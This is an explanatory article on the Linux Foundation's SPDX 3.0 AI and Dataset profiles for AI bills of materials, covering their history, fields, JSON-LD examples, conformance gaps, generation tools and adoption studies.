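# The SPDX 3.0 AI and Dataset profiles: the Linux Foundation's AI bill of materials

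## What SPDX is and how it came to cover AI

SPDX, the System Package Data Exchange, is an open standard for writing machine-readable lists of what a computer system contains. It is a project of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts Linux and many other open-source projects. For most of its history, SPDX dealt only with software. Version 3.0, released on 16 April 2024, added an AI profile for describing models and a Dataset profile for describing data. Together with the rest of SPDX, the two profiles form an AI bill of materials (AI BOM), an inventory that lists models and datasets alongside the software around them.

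A format like SPDX gives people a place to record information, but it doesn't ensure that they record it or that what they write is correct.

### One vulnerable library, one fine-tuned model

The AI BOM extends the software bill of materials (SBOM), an idea borrowed from manufacturing, where a bill of materials lists the parts and sub-assemblies in a product. An SBOM lists the components in a piece of software, along with each one's supplier, version, licence and dependencies (the other components it needs to work).

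Suppose a company sells forty products, and researchers announce that versions 1.2 to 1.6 of an open-source library for unpacking compressed files let an attacker take over the machine. The company's engineers may not have chosen that library but received it inside a document viewer from an outside supplier, who got it with an image toolkit. Without SBOMs, someone has to search the code of all forty products and write to the suppliers. If every product has an SBOM, a program can look up the library's name and version in the forty lists, follow the dependency links upwards and return the products that need a patch. In its draft of a new edition of the SPDX standard, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2026) likewise says that repairing a vulnerability begins with knowing which version is in use. ISO also gives a reason for having a common format, which is that many organisations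 use the same open-source packages and each repeats the same analysis of licences and contents because it has no easy way to share the results.

One of those products might also contain a language model that the company made by fine-tuning (training further) a freely available model on letters from its own customers. An SBOM will list the code libraries that run the model. It can also list the file of weights, the learned numbers that determine the model's behaviour, as another file with a checksum. If it later emerges that the original model's training data included medical records, or that someone had planted a backdoor in that model, the company will need to know which of its products contain it, as it did with the library. The SBOM will not be much help, because nobody can search a weights file for the data that shaped it, and the fine-tuned file has a different checksum from the original.

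*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2026) describes the gap more generally. The quality and origin of data affect how well and how fairly a model works, and each round of pre-training, fine-tuning and redeployment adds to a chain of provenance that ordinary SBOMs do not capture. AI developers already had documents for such matters, the best known being model cards, but the paper argues that these describe a model or dataset in isolation, when in practice it is usually a small part of a much larger piece of software. The plan was therefore to extend an existing SBOM format instead of inventing another document for AI alone.

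### From licence data to systems

SPDX began in 2010. According to the Object Management Group (OMG), a standards consortium that later joined the work, the founders wanted to help organisations check that the licences of open-source software suited their intended uses. Version 1.0 followed in August 2011. The scope then widened, according to a short history by Dublin Core, a metadata standards organisation. Version 2.0 in 2015 added documents that cover several packages and the relationships between them, and version 2.1 a year later added references to public records of known vulnerabilities. On 9 September 2021, SPDX (2021) announced that its specification had become an international standard, ISO/IEC 5962:2021. The text of that standard is SPDX version 2.2.1.

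By then a larger redesign was under way. In the first weeks of 2021 the SPDX developers merged their work with a parallel effort by OMG and the Consortium for Information & Software Quality to define an exchange format for SBOM tools. According to ISO's draft, the merged group sometimes stalled while one side caught up with questions the other had already argued through. The group produced version 3.0, which has a new data model and a new name, with the S in SPDX now standing for "System" instead of "Software". Kate Stewart of the Linux Foundation explained the change in a 2024 podcast interview quoted on the SPDX AI Working Group's *Publications* page: in the supply chain "it isn't just software and hardware anymore, it's now realistically data."

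Reading the AI fields requires three concepts from the new model. An element is anything that an SPDX document describes, such as a package, a file, a person or an organisation. Every element has its own identifier and a record of who created the description and when. The SPDX AI Working Group gives a minimal example, an invented model called "sentiment-classifier", written in JSON-LD, a text format for linked data. Its element has the type AIPackage, which describes AI models and AI software. An AIPackage is a special case of the general software package, so some of the entries would suit any program, such as the version number (1.1.2) and the download address. Other entries are specific to AI, including the number of passes through the training data (100) and the F1 score (0.4669192), a common measure of how well a classifier performs.

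A relationship is a typed link from one element to others. For example, the "trainedOn" link runs from an AIPackage to a DatasetPackage, the kind of element that describes a dataset. The company with the medical records lacked links like this. If its suppliers had recorded them, it could start from the suspect dataset, find every model with a trainedOn link to it, and then find the products that contain those models.

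A profile is a part of SPDX that adds fields and rules for one purpose. ISO's draft lists nine: Core, Software, Security, Licensing, Dataset, AI, Build, Lite and Extension. Only Core is mandatory, so a firm that cares just about licences can ignore the AI fields, and a research group can describe a dataset without cataloguing any software. The specification sets the minimum and maximum number of times each field can appear. A field marked 0..1 is optional and can appear at most once, one marked 1..1 must appear exactly once, and one marked 1..* must appear at least once.

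Because the rules have this form, a program can test a document against them. The draft requires two checks on a JSON-LD file. One tests its structure against a schema, and the other tests its elements and links against a formal model of the permitted combinations. Meeting a profile's rules is called conformance, and it doesn't show that the information in the document is true. For example, if the working group changed the F1 score of its invented classifier to 0.99, the file would still pass.

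### Choosing the fields

The AI Working Group formed within the SPDX community in 2021. The fullest account of its work is a paper by its own members, Gopi Krishnan Rajbahadur and colleagues, so the history below reflects their perspective. Four people recur in it, and together they wrote the Linux Foundation's October 2024 white paper on using the profiles: Stewart, Karen Bennet of the IEEE (the engineers' professional association), Rajbahadur of Queen's University in Canada, and Arthit Suriyawongkul of the ADAPT Centre at Trinity College Dublin. Suriyawongkul presented a mapping of the EU AI Act's information requirements onto SPDX on the day version 3.0 came out.

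The group held hour-long weekly meetings online, open to anyone, and made decisions by consensus. It first recruited by invitation and word of mouth, and a public mailing list followed in June 2022. Scientists, developers, product managers and licensing lawyers took part. Companies also contributed. In the release announcement, the Linux Foundation's *SPDX 3.0 Revolutionizes Software Management in Systems with Enhanced Functionality* (2024), Huawei's representative said the firm had contributed a dozen proposals for the AI BOM.

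By May 2024 the group had held 82 meetings with 92 different participants. Anyone could make proposals or raise objections, but a much smaller number did the sustained work, and only 20 people attended more than six meetings. According to the paper, people left when their employers' priorities changed, and important tasks stayed unfinished, until the group set up a rotating core of members with the authority to make decisions.

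In early 2022 the members simply listed everything that an AI BOM might contain. From July they compared the list with three kinds of document that AI researchers had already proposed:

- Model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2019, are short documents on a model's uses, training, performance and limits.
- Datasheets, from Timnit Gebru and colleagues, do something similar for datasets, with questions about why and how the makers collected the data.
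- FactSheets, from IBM, take their model from the declarations of conformity that suppliers issue for other products.

The group considered 103 candidate fields, including its own members' proposals and fields taken from existing tools. It aimed to find those widely recognised as useful rather than carry everything over.

A candidate field had to be relevant to the purposes of an AI BOM, there had to be a way to represent it, and the group had to agree that it was necessary. Representing several of the fields required changes to SPDX's underlying data model, which had to go through the technical team responsible for the whole specification. By its own count, the group kept 36 fields, about a third of the candidates. The fields left out included those for a model's configuration and deployment environment, which the group judged too complicated to capture for now and put off to a later version.

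The tests followed from a decision to put adoption ahead of completeness. Early drafts tried to cover every detail of an AI system, and each time practitioners objected that most organisations don't keep such detailed records. Rajbahadur and colleagues also give other reasons. Model cards prescribe many fields, and over 60% of the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, lack a complete card. A full AI BOM for a self-driving car could run to several gigabytes. Some of the information is not available to anyone outside the original project, and even ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image collections widely used in AI research, do not fully disclose where their pictures came from. So the group made only a few fields mandatory, choosing those that real projects were most likely to have already recorded and that would also be useful to regulators or auditors.

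For bias, for example, the group settled on a single field, knownBias, rather than a separate field for each way a dataset can be skewed, such as by age, sex, region, dialect or camera type. The field records only biases that someone has documented, so it is easy to fill in and doesn't force the author to speculate. But a missing entry is hard to interpret. The dataset's makers may have tested for bias and found none, never tested for it, or tested and chosen not to record the result. A checklist of particular biases would have separated these cases better if people had been willing to complete it, but the experience with model cards gives little reason to think that many would.

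Because the approach favours what organisations already record, it will tend to leave out, or leave optional, what they have never bothered to find out, including some of what an outsider would most like to know. The group's answer is that a standard can grow only if people use it, so it should start with a small core. That seems reasonable for a voluntary format, but it depends on later versions filling the gaps.

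Outside feedback changed the design in several places. Someone at a 2023 conference asked how anyone would search the fields for energy use and performance metrics, which were then free text. The group replaced the text with structured values, so the invented classifier's energy use appears as a number with a unit. Participants in OpenChain, a Linux Foundation project on licence compliance, prompted the group to add a field for standards that a model already meets. At a meeting in Japan, the group learned that tracking the lineage of models and data separately would put people off, so it merged the two into one field on data collection.

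The public consultation proper began on 8 May 2023 with the first release candidate, a near-final draft for testing. The Linux Foundation's *SPDX Announces 3.0 Release Candidate with New Use Cases* (2023) asked for feedback, particularly from makers of SBOM tools. Over the following year people submitted 20 changes to the AI and dataset parts, and the group accepted 16. The second candidate, released in February 2024, included a reworked model and left toolmakers about two months to adapt before the final release on 16 April. The group had drawn up its list of fields in 2022, just before the surge of products that run on large language models, and it has left prompts and agents to version 3.1.

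### Standing as a formal standard

By design, an open community writes and tests an SPDX specification before submitting it for formal standardization. The usual route goes through a standards body from the start, with set stages and ballots, and Rajbahadur and colleagues estimate that it takes two to three years at ISO. They count speed among the advantages of the open route, which the working group followed, but the profiles still took about three years from the group's formation to release, not counting the formal stages. Outsiders could, however, read and try out drafts well before the end.

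Two standards bodies have since taken up version 3.0. OMG published it in March 2025 as its own formal specification, *System Package Data Exchange (SPDX)* (2025). ISO is considering the text as the second edition of ISO/IEC 5962, under a procedure for specifications that already exist elsewhere. A twelve-week ballot opened on 16 March 2026, according to *ISO/IEC DIS 5962* (2026), an entry by Serbia's standards institute (ISS). In late June, ISO's catalogue listed the voting as closed and the document as still a draft. In September 2026, SPDX's *Specifications* page listed 3.0 as the current version but the 2021 edition as the international standard, which suggests that ISO had not yet published the revision.

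A contract or procurement rule that requires SPDX "according to ISO/IEC 5962:2021" refers to version 2.2.1, which has neither an AI profile nor a Dataset profile.

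## What the profiles record about models and datasets

The AI profile adds 15 fields to those of an ordinary software package, and the Dataset profile adds 13. Version 3.0.1 of the SPDX specification, a patch release of 3.0, defines these fields and the kind of value each one takes, which determines how much a program can check.

| Kind of value | Fields for models (AIPackage) | Fields for datasets (DatasetPackage) | What a program can check |
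|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | typeOfModel, domain, informationAboutTraining, modelDataPreprocessing, informationAboutApplication, modelExplainability, limitation, standardCompliance | dataCollectionProcess, dataPreprocessing, datasetNoise, datasetUpdateMechanism, knownBias, anonymizationMethodUsed, intendedUse | That there is some text |
| Fixed list | safetyRiskAssessment, autonomyType, useSensitivePersonalInformation | datasetType, datasetAvailability, confidentialityLevel, hasSensitivePersonalInformation | That the value is on the list |
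| Key-value pairs | hyperparameter, metric, metricDecisionThreshold | sensor | That each entry has the right structure |
| Numbers | energyConsumption (with a unit) | datasetSize (in bytes) | That the value is a number |

More than half of the fields are free text. A person can read and judge a paragraph on how a dataset was collected, but a program can do little more than search it for keywords.

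The JSON-LD fragments below describe one of the models in SimpleHTR, an open-source program for reading handwriting, and the dataset used to train it. The model takes a picture of a single handwritten word and returns the word as text. Its developer trained it on IAM, a collection of scanned English handwriting from the University of Bern. The names are real, but the dates, version numbers, settings, scores and addresses are placeholders.

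### The model entry

An entry starts with identity and supply:

```json
{
  "type": "ai_AIPackage",
  "spdxId": "urn:example:word-model",
  "creationInfo": "_:record1",
  "name": "SimpleHTR word model",
  "software_packageVersion": "1.0",
  "software_primaryPurpose": "model",
  "software_downloadLocation": "urn:example:word-model-files",
  "suppliedBy": "urn:example:maintainer",
  "releaseTime": "2021-01-01T00:00:00Z"
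}
```

Fields that start with "software_" come from the Software profile, those that start with "ai_" come from the AI profile, and those without a prefix come from Core. The creationInfo line points to the record of the description's origin. The description may have been written years after the model was made, and by someone else. In practice the download location would be a web address.

The fields specific to AI go into the same entry:

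```json
"ai_typeOfModel": ["supervised neural network"],
"ai_domain": ["handwriting recognition"],
"ai_hyperparameter": [
  {"type": "DictionaryEntry", "key": "batch size", "value": "500"}
],
"ai_metric": [
  {"type": "DictionaryEntry", "key": "character error rate", "value": "0.10"}
],
"ai_limitation": "Reads single words, not whole pages",
"ai_autonomyType": "noAssertion"
```

The typeOfModel field records the general approach, such as supervised or reinforcement learning. The domain field records the area where the model should work well. Both are free text, so one author may write "handwriting recognition" and another "computer vision", and a search for either phrase will miss some relevant models.

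Three fields cover training. The informationAboutTraining field holds a prose account of the data, algorithms and techniques, including any fine-tuning. The modelDataPreprocessing field records how the developer prepared the data before training, which for SimpleHTR includes scaling every picture to a standard size. The hyperparameter field lists settings the developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate or the number of layers, as key-value pairs. The profile has no dedicated field for the number of parameters (the learned values in a model) or the computation used in training, but an author can include either in the prose.

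Evaluation results go into metric, also as key-value pairs. The specification has no list of approved keys, so a program that searches for "character error rate" will miss a supplier who writes "CER". The values are also text, so "0.10", "10%" and "good" are all valid. The companion field, metricDecisionThreshold, matters for models that output a probability. For example, a spam filter might flag every message it scores above 0.5, and raising that threshold would change both the share of spam it catches and the number of false alarms. According to SPDX, each threshold should match an entry in metric, but the profile's conformance rules don't include a test for this.

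Four fields cover a model's limits and risks. The first, limitation, is free text and, according to SPDX, may not be exhaustive. The autonomyType field takes "yes" if the system is fully automated, "no" if a human is involved in any of its decisions, or "noAssertion" if the author declines to say. A system whose operators review one decision in a thousand therefore gets the same "no" as one whose operators review them all. The useSensitivePersonalInformation field takes the same three values and covers both training and later use, so a "yes" doesn't distinguish between a model trained on personal data and one whose users may enter such data.

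The values of the safetyRiskAssessment field, from most to least severe, are serious, high, medium and low. They come from an EU method that helps authorities assess the general safety of products under a 2008 regulation. The specification states that they are not the risk classes of the EU AI Act. "High" is especially easy to misread, because it is the second-highest level of danger on the product-safety scale, whereas "high-risk" in the AI Act is a legal category with its own duties. A compliance officer who searched a company's AI BOMs for "high" to find systems in that legal category would get the wrong list. The profile has no field for who made the assessment.

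Energy use has the most elaborate structure. An author can give separate figures for training, fine-tuning and inference (running the finished model), each with a quantity and a unit, which can be kilowatt-hours, megajoules or "other". A program can convert and add up figures in the first two units, but it can't tell measurements from estimates, because SPDX allows both and has no field to distinguish them. The total for inference depends on how often people use the model, but no field records whether the figure covers one prediction or a year of service. A program also can't catch a misplaced decimal point, such as the one in the specification's own explanation of the field, which gives 0.042 as the value to enter for 0.0042 kilowatt-hours.

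The remaining fields are all free text. The informationAboutApplication field covers how the surrounding software uses the model, including outside services and hardware requirements. The modelExplainability field covers methods of explaining the model's results, and standardCompliance covers standards the software meets, whether or not a law requires them.

### The dataset entry

IAM gets an entry of its own. This fragment leaves out the supply details, which resemble the model's:

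```json
{
  "type": "dataset_DatasetPackage",
  "spdxId": "urn:example:iam",
  "name": "IAM Handwriting Database",
  "dataset_datasetType": ["image"],
  "dataset_intendedUse": "Non-commercial research",
  "dataset_knownBias": ["All samples are in English"],
  "dataset_hasSensitivePersonalInformation": "yes"
}
```

The list for datasetType has 14 values, including image, text, audio, video, sensor, timeseries, "other" and "noAssertion". An author may need to choose several. IAM, for example, consists of images, but each one has a transcription, which would justify adding "text". SPDX also notes that labelled images could count as "categorical", so two careful authors could easily describe the same collection differently.

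The datasetSize field records a dataset's size in bytes. This helps with planning storage, but it doesn't show how many examples the dataset contains, since a gigabyte of text holds far more than a gigabyte of scans. The profile has no separate field for the number of records or people represented. For the IAM handwriting database, the number of writers would have to go into dataCollectionProcess, a free-text account of where the data came from and how its makers gathered it. If they used a sensor, such as a thermometer or camera, they can record its calibration as a key-value pair.

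The dataPreprocessing field describes the steps that turned raw material into the dataset, such as cutting IAM's scanned pages into single words. The model has a separate modelDataPreprocessing field, which is sensible because many developers can train on the same dataset and each may prepare it differently. The datasetNoise field covers errors and unreliable samples. The knownBias field can appear any number of times, so an author can list biases one by one, but only as free text. The datasetUpdateMechanism field, also text, describes how the dataset is updated.

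The hasSensitivePersonalInformation field records whether a dataset contains sensitive personal information, as yes, no or noAssertion, and anonymizationMethodUsed describes any steps taken to hide people's identities. SPDX's definition of sensitive information includes anything that allows conclusions about a person's identity. Handwriting fits that definition, and researchers have used IAM to test methods of identifying writers, so the fragment has "yes". An author who thought only of names and medical details might well have put "no", which would also pass validation.

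Confidentiality follows the Traffic Light Protocol, a scheme that security teams use for sharing sensitive reports. "Red" data is for named recipients only, and "amber" data is for specific organisations and their clients who need to know. "Green" data can circulate within a community of peers, and "clear" data can go to anyone. Availability has five values:

- directDownload: anyone can download the data.
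- clickthrough: users must first accept terms on a web page.
- registration: users must register by email but need not accept terms.
- query: the public can retrieve parts of the data but not all of it at once.
- scrapingScript: the provider doesn't hand over the data, and users reassemble it themselves, typically with a script.

None of these fits a dataset that its owner never shares. The company in the earlier example, which fine-tuned a model on customers' letters, would have to leave datasetAvailability out. The download location is mandatory, but the company could presumably give an internal address. The list works best for public research datasets that outsiders can already inspect.

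### Linking the model to its data

So far the two entries are independent. A third element connects them:

```json
{
  "type": "Relationship",
  "spdxId": "urn:example:link1",
  "creationInfo": "_:record1",
  "relationshipType": "trainedOn",
  "from": "urn:example:word-model",
  "to": ["urn:example:iam"]
}
```

The model's developer could have named IAM in the text of informationAboutTraining instead of linking to it. A person would learn the same thing either way, but a program can follow a link without interpreting prose. The program can trace a suspect dataset to the models trained on it, or go from the model to IAM's intended use, known biases and licence.

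Linking a model to its training data helps people check licences. SimpleHTR's code carries the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, whereas the IAM dataset is for non-commercial research. Someone who looked only at the code would see no obstacle to selling a product built on it. A tool that follows the link can show both sets of terms together and alert a lawyer. It can't settle the legal question of whether the restriction on the data extends to a model trained on it.

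The link depends on consistent identifiers. If another supplier describes IAM in its own document and gives it a new identifier, a search for "urn:example:iam" won't find that supplier's models, and the tool will have to match names or download addresses instead. If a model has several training datasets, an author can list them all in one relationship and state in the optional completeness field whether the list is complete.

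### What a conformant entry must contain

All 15 of the AI profile's own fields are optional. Of the Dataset profile's own fields, only datasetType is mandatory. The other required items are general facts about a package, some of which are optional in the Software profile. The table lists the requirements in version 3.0.1.

| Item | Model | Dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier, name and creation record | Required | Required |
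| Download location, primary purpose and release time | Required | Required |
| Version (packageVersion) | Required | Optional |
| Supplier (suppliedBy) | Required | Optional |
| Originator (originatedBy) | Optional | Required, exactly one |
| Build time (builtTime) | Optional | Required |
| datasetType | Does not apply | Required, at least one |
| Links to a declared and a concluded licence | Required | Required |

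This comes to ten items for a model and eleven for a dataset. *Implementing AI Bill of Materials (AI BOM) with SPDX 3.0* (Bennet, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2025), a white paper on using the profiles, puts the number of mandatory fields at five for models and six for datasets in its text, but marks ten and eleven in its tables. Both pairs of totals can be derived from the specification. Each profile makes five inherited fields mandatory, and datasetType brings the dataset total to six. Adding the identifier, name, creation record and two licence links gives ten and eleven.

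Bennet and colleagues give a total of 36 fields but list 20 for models and 18 for datasets. Those two counts match the specification if they cover each profile's own fields plus the five inherited ones. Three of the inherited fields (download location, primary purpose and release time) appear on both lists, so there are 35 different fields, one fewer than the paper's total. The paper also lists datasetType as both mandatory and optional. In the specification it is mandatory, but "noAssertion" is an acceptable value.

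Under the rules in the table, a model's supplier must be named but its originator need not be, so a company that passes on somebody else's model can name itself and omit the original developer. A dataset must have exactly one originator, which is awkward for a collection that several institutions built together. A checksum is optional for both models and datasets, and without one a reader can't be sure whether an entry describes the weights file on their machine.

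Beyond these field requirements, SPDX's *AI* page has just two conformance rules: every model must have exactly one link to a declared licence and exactly one to a concluded licence. The declared licence is the one the package's makers state, and the concluded licence is the one the SPDX document's author believes applies. The *Dataset* page has the same two rules for datasets, and the Lite profile, a minimal set of information for licence compliance, has them for ordinary software packages. These rules all concern licensing, the subject SPDX began with in 2010.

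Both of these links can point to NoAssertionLicense instead of an actual licence. SPDX allows this when the author tried to determine the licence and failed, never tried, or chose to provide no information, and a reader can't tell which of these applies. A separate value, NoneLicense, means that the author looked and concluded that there is no licence.

Neither rule includes trainedOn, which the white paper also lists as optional, so a model entry can conform without naming any training data. For SimpleHTR, the first fragment above would be enough with the records it points to and two licence links leading to "no assertion". A reader would learn the model's name, version, supplier, release date and download address, but nothing about IAM, the error rate or the restriction to single words. Under SPDX's *Conformance* chapter, a software tool can also conform to the AI profile without supporting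 the Dataset profile.

The profiles have few mandatory fields because, as Rajbahadur and colleagues describe, the working group decided to require only what projects were likely to have on record already. Even a short list is easy to get wrong. The SPDX AI Working Group's example of an invented sentiment classifier includes several optional fields but lacks the mandatory supplier and release time. It would need both, along with the licence links, to meet the requirements.

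A customer who writes "must conform to the SPDX AI profile" into a contract can receive a valid document with no AI-specific information in it. To have the document identify the training data or give test results, the customer has to name trainedOn, metric and any other fields they want in the contract.

### What version 3.1 would change

Version 3.1 is still a proposal. SPDX (2026) announced the first release candidate on 26 January, for testing, and warned that some features might change or disappear before the final release. SPDX's posts up to August contain no later announcement about 3.1. ISO's draft international standard is based on 3.0, so it would not include the additions in 3.1.

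Most of what is new in the SPDX 3.1 candidate is outside AI, in profiles for safety, services, hardware, supply chains and operations. In her February 2026 slides, *What's new in SPDX 3.1*, Bennet also lists the AI and Dataset profiles as updated. She describes more consistent field names, better descriptions and examples, and more information on provenance and for regulations and standards, including the AI Act. The number of relationship types across SPDX rises from 59 to 76. SPDX's *DatasetType* page for 3.1 has the same 14 values as in version 3.0.1.

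The working group had put off agents and prompts until version 3.1, but Bennet's slides include agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks by using tools) in the plans for a second release candidate. The slides don't mention prompts separately or describe a specific link for fine-tuning, though the work on provenance could cover fine-tuning. In version 3.0, an author can already connect a fine-tuned model to its parent with a general descendantOf link and give other details in informationAboutTraining.

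For anything else, organisations can add their own fields through SPDX 3.0's Extension profile. A company could use it to record an agent's prompts and tools, but only partners who know the company's format could interpret them. OWASP, a software security non-profit, wants to define a shared extension for agents. According to its *AgBOM with SPDX* page, the specification is still under development and the project is looking for contributors.

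## Producing an AI BOM and how well it works

To write the SimpleHTR entry shown earlier, an author would have to collect facts from several places. The version number and licence are in the code repository, the batch size is in the training script, and the error rate is in the training log, if the developer kept one. IAM's terms of use are on the dataset's website. The model's limitations may not be written down anywhere, in which case the author would have to work them out or ask the developer.

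The author then creates elements for the model, the dataset and the people or organisations behind them, connects them with relationships such as trainedOn, and runs the file through a validator. Retraining the model changes the weights, their checksum and probably the error rate, so someone has to update the AI BOM. *AIBoMGen* (2026), a paper on a tool that generates signed AI BOMs during training, calls this manual upkeep a significant barrier to adoption.

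### How AIGen fills in the fields

Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues (2026), in *AIGen*, describe a generator that automates much of this work and writes SPDX 3.0 files in JSON-LD. It builds on MLflow, an open-source platform that logs training runs. The user lists the fields to fill and the sources to search in a configuration file, and AIGen then runs up to four collectors:

- The MLflow collector retrieves versions, hyperparameters and metrics from the training log.
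- The GitHub collector gives training scripts and documentation to a language model, which writes summaries for the free-text fields.
- The Kaggle collector works out a dataset's type from its headers and metadata, without processing the raw files.
- The Hugging Face collector retrieves model cards, licence tags, revision details and download addresses.

For each field, the user ranks the collectors. If the first finds nothing, AIGen tries the next, so the same field may be filled from a log in one project and by a language model reading the documentation in another. SPDX keeps one creation record for each element, not for each field, so that record can't show which values came from a language model.

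The developers tried AIGen on eight open-source projects, including one on COVID X-rays and one on predicting air quality. They first added MLflow logging to the training scripts, which gave AIGen better records than it would find in many projects. The language model they used, DeepSeek-r1 8B, is small enough to run locally, so a company can keep its code on its own machines.

AIGen produced 124 fields, or about 15 per project. The developers rated 59% of them perfect and 32% good (only minor omissions). The other 9%, about 11 fields, had larger gaps or factual errors. Hyperparameters and metrics taken from logs were consistently perfect. The language model did well when the code or documentation was explicit, but it sometimes invented details or missed context in long files, which AIGen feeds to it in overlapping pieces. It also did poorly on the fields describing limitations, because the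 projects often didn't contain that information. A stronger model would probably write better summaries, but it still couldn't report limitations that nobody had tested for.

### What validation can detect

AIGen validates its output as a last step. If a required field is missing, it logs the problem and carries on, leaving a person to fill the gap later. That is sensible for a first draft, but a generated file may not conform to the profile, so a customer who receives one should validate it again.

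A validator will catch a missing supplier, a safety rating that isn't on the permitted list, or text where there should be a number. It can't check whether an error rate or a trainedOn link is correct, or whether the AI BOM describes an earlier version of the model. A customer can detect an outdated AI BOM by comparing its checksum, if it has one, with that of the weights file. Checking the error rate requires running the model on test data. Checking the training data is much harder, and an outsider usually has to rely on what the developer says.

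### Three tests of the standard

Rajbahadur and colleagues report three tests of whether the fields meet real needs. Members of their team, which includes the standard's main authors, did a mapping exercise and interviews. A group at a large software company ran an industrial trial.

The mapping exercise started from six uses for an AI BOM, such as responding to vulnerabilities and assessing third-party models. A working group convened by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had set these out in June 2025. These uses were too general to test directly, so Elyas Rashno, one of the paper's authors, extracted 46 specific requirements from eight studies. One requirement was to record each dataset's original sources and any limits on redistribution. The team found at least one SPDX field for each of the 46. It then presented the results to 12 people at a meeting of the CISA group and four from the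 SPDX group. They broadly agreed with the method but said a line-by-line review would take longer.

This result shows what an author can express in SPDX but doesn't measure what authors record. The test is also easy to pass because the free-text fields can hold almost anything.

The team recruited ten practitioners from outside the working group for interviews between 2022 and mid-2023, before the standard's release. Interviewers asked what information they needed to trace an AI system without showing them the proposed fields, which made the interviews a better test of whether the group had missed something. SPDX 3.0 had a place for everything the participants asked for except configuration and deployment, which the working group had already postponed. But some of the matches are loose. The team matched "hardware" to the fields for sensors and energy use, neither of which identifies the processor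 that runs a model.

The interviews also suggest that documentation is often missing because the people who want the information are often not the ones who would have to write it down. A lead data scientist wanted to know what data a model was trained on, which demographic groups it covered, what biases it had and how the developer had tested the model's accuracy. A machine learning engineer at a startup said that his company usually gave documentation a low priority, and that he then spent a lot of time explaining things in person.

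The industrial trial ran from June to September 2024 at an unnamed multinational. Security architects, data scientists and developers compared the AI BOM fields with the company's existing paperwork. The fields covered everything in its internal ethics and legal checklists, and could supply 60% of the fields in its model cards. For models from third parties, web scraping and services such as Hugging Face's filled 40% of the AI BOM fields. The other 60% would have to come from the supplier or stay blank. Rajbahadur and colleagues don't say how many models the team tried or whether the values it collected were correct.

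### How much information public models provide

A much larger study found similar results, though for CycloneDX, the main rival format. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an OWASP generator to create AI BOMs for 97,940 models, each with more than 100 downloads. Because the researchers made these files themselves, the study measures how much a tool can extract from public pages, not what developers publish as AI BOMs. Many items on the generator's checklist have the same names as SPDX's AI fields.

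| Information | Share of generated AI BOMs that contain it |
|---|---|
| Supplier | 99.99% |
| Licence | 73% |
| Datasets | 39% |
| Hyperparameters | 25% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Safety risk assessment | 10% |
| Energy consumption | 0.02% (19 files) |
| Metrics, intended use, information about training | 0% |

The zeros probably have more to do with the generator than with the models. Hugging Face pages can include test results, and it is unlikely that none of the nearly 98,000 models had any. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the tool extracts information may affect which fields appear. But the documentation itself also varies. Among models that cite a research paper, 65% list a dataset, compared with 35% of the others.

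Almost every file had a model description, but only 211 (0.22%) contained more than placeholder text. A check for whether the field was present would have passed nearly all of them.

### Who uses SPDX for AI

Published SPDX AI BOMs seem to be rare, although nobody appears to have counted them directly. The nearest evidence concerns ordinary SBOMs. Novikov, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-driven Software Bill of Materials on GitHub*, searched 26,823 code repositories, most of them popular, for SBOMs that developers had made for security or licensing. They found 620 files in 152 repositories. SPDX was the more common format, with 336 files, but none used version 3.0, which had been out for a year. The search may have missed version 3.0 files because it looked for the text "SPDXID", which that version writes as "spdxId". It also couldn't find documents that companies exchange privately.

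Tools were also slow to arrive. *The State of SBOM Tools* (2025) found that only 5 of 456 repositories for SPDX tools advertised support for version 3.0. The researchers collected their data when 2.3 was still the latest version, so the figure measures support before 3.0 was released. AIGen now writes its files with SPDX's own Java library, but the OWASP generator and ALOHA, another tool for Hugging Face models, produce CycloneDX.

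Friedman and Leiserson (2026) report that several companies sell AI BOM services, and that more than one major contractor claims to make AI BOMs for its own use. Their memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, *Driving AI Transparency*, doesn't name the contractors or the formats.

SPDX's own *Implementing an AI BOM* (2024), a post introducing its white paper, described adoption as slow and many AI BOMs as incomplete or inaccurate. It attributed these problems to gaps in developers' knowledge and the complexity of AI systems. Friedman and Leiserson put more weight on the market. Suppliers have no agreed minimum for what an AI BOM should contain. The G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies have published a list of 48 "minimum elements", but none is mandatory, and some, such as "security controls", are too open-ended to record consistently. Without a clear target, a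 supplier may do too little or spend money collecting data that nobody uses. Customers and regulators have also given suppliers little reason to produce AI BOMs.

Another obstacle is that many of the largest commercial developers treat their training data as a trade secret, so information on its origin is often missing for the most widely used models. Friedman and Leiserson want AI BOMs to record such gaps explicitly as known unknowns. SPDX's noAssertion values partly do this, but they don't give the reason for a gap.

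The memo recommends working on supply and demand together. If governments required AI BOMs now, each customer might ask for something different. If experts negotiated a common minimum with no prospect of a requirement, suppliers could dismiss it as an academic exercise. Friedman and Leiserson suggest that contracts and rules first require suppliers to keep an internal inventory of models and data and to answer questions about it. The payment card industry already has a similar rule for software components. Meanwhile, a broad group would agree on the minimum contents, and a phased timetable would lead to full AI BOMs. They admit that the interim step is weak because customers would have to trust a supplier's statement that the inventory exists and is good enough.

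Their own proposed starting list for models includes a checksum or equivalent and the organisation that originally made the model. Both are optional in SPDX, so a document could conform to the AI profile without including either.

### CycloneDX, AIRS and TAIBOM

CycloneDX comes from OWASP and is standardized as ECMA-424. It has had components for models and datasets since version 1.5, released in 2023. A model's entry can contain a model card with training parameters, ethical considerations and the provenance of data, so CycloneDX can record much of the same information as SPDX's AI profile. Its users also had fewer changes to make before they could use the AI features. Of the 284 CycloneDX files that Novikov and colleagues found, 148 used version 1.5 or 1.6. These were ordinary SBOMs, but the versions they used could already describe a model. An SPDX 2.3 user has to move to a redesigned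 data model first.

In *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond*, Nathanson, Lee and colleagues (2025) at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory found gaps in both formats for security testing. They had designed a long AI BOM of their own and tried to complete it for Meta's Llama 3.3 models, but many of the questions required information that was unpublished or that they couldn't verify. They concluded that a list of ingredients wasn't enough and built AI Risk Scanning (AIRS), which tests a model's files and records the results as evidence.

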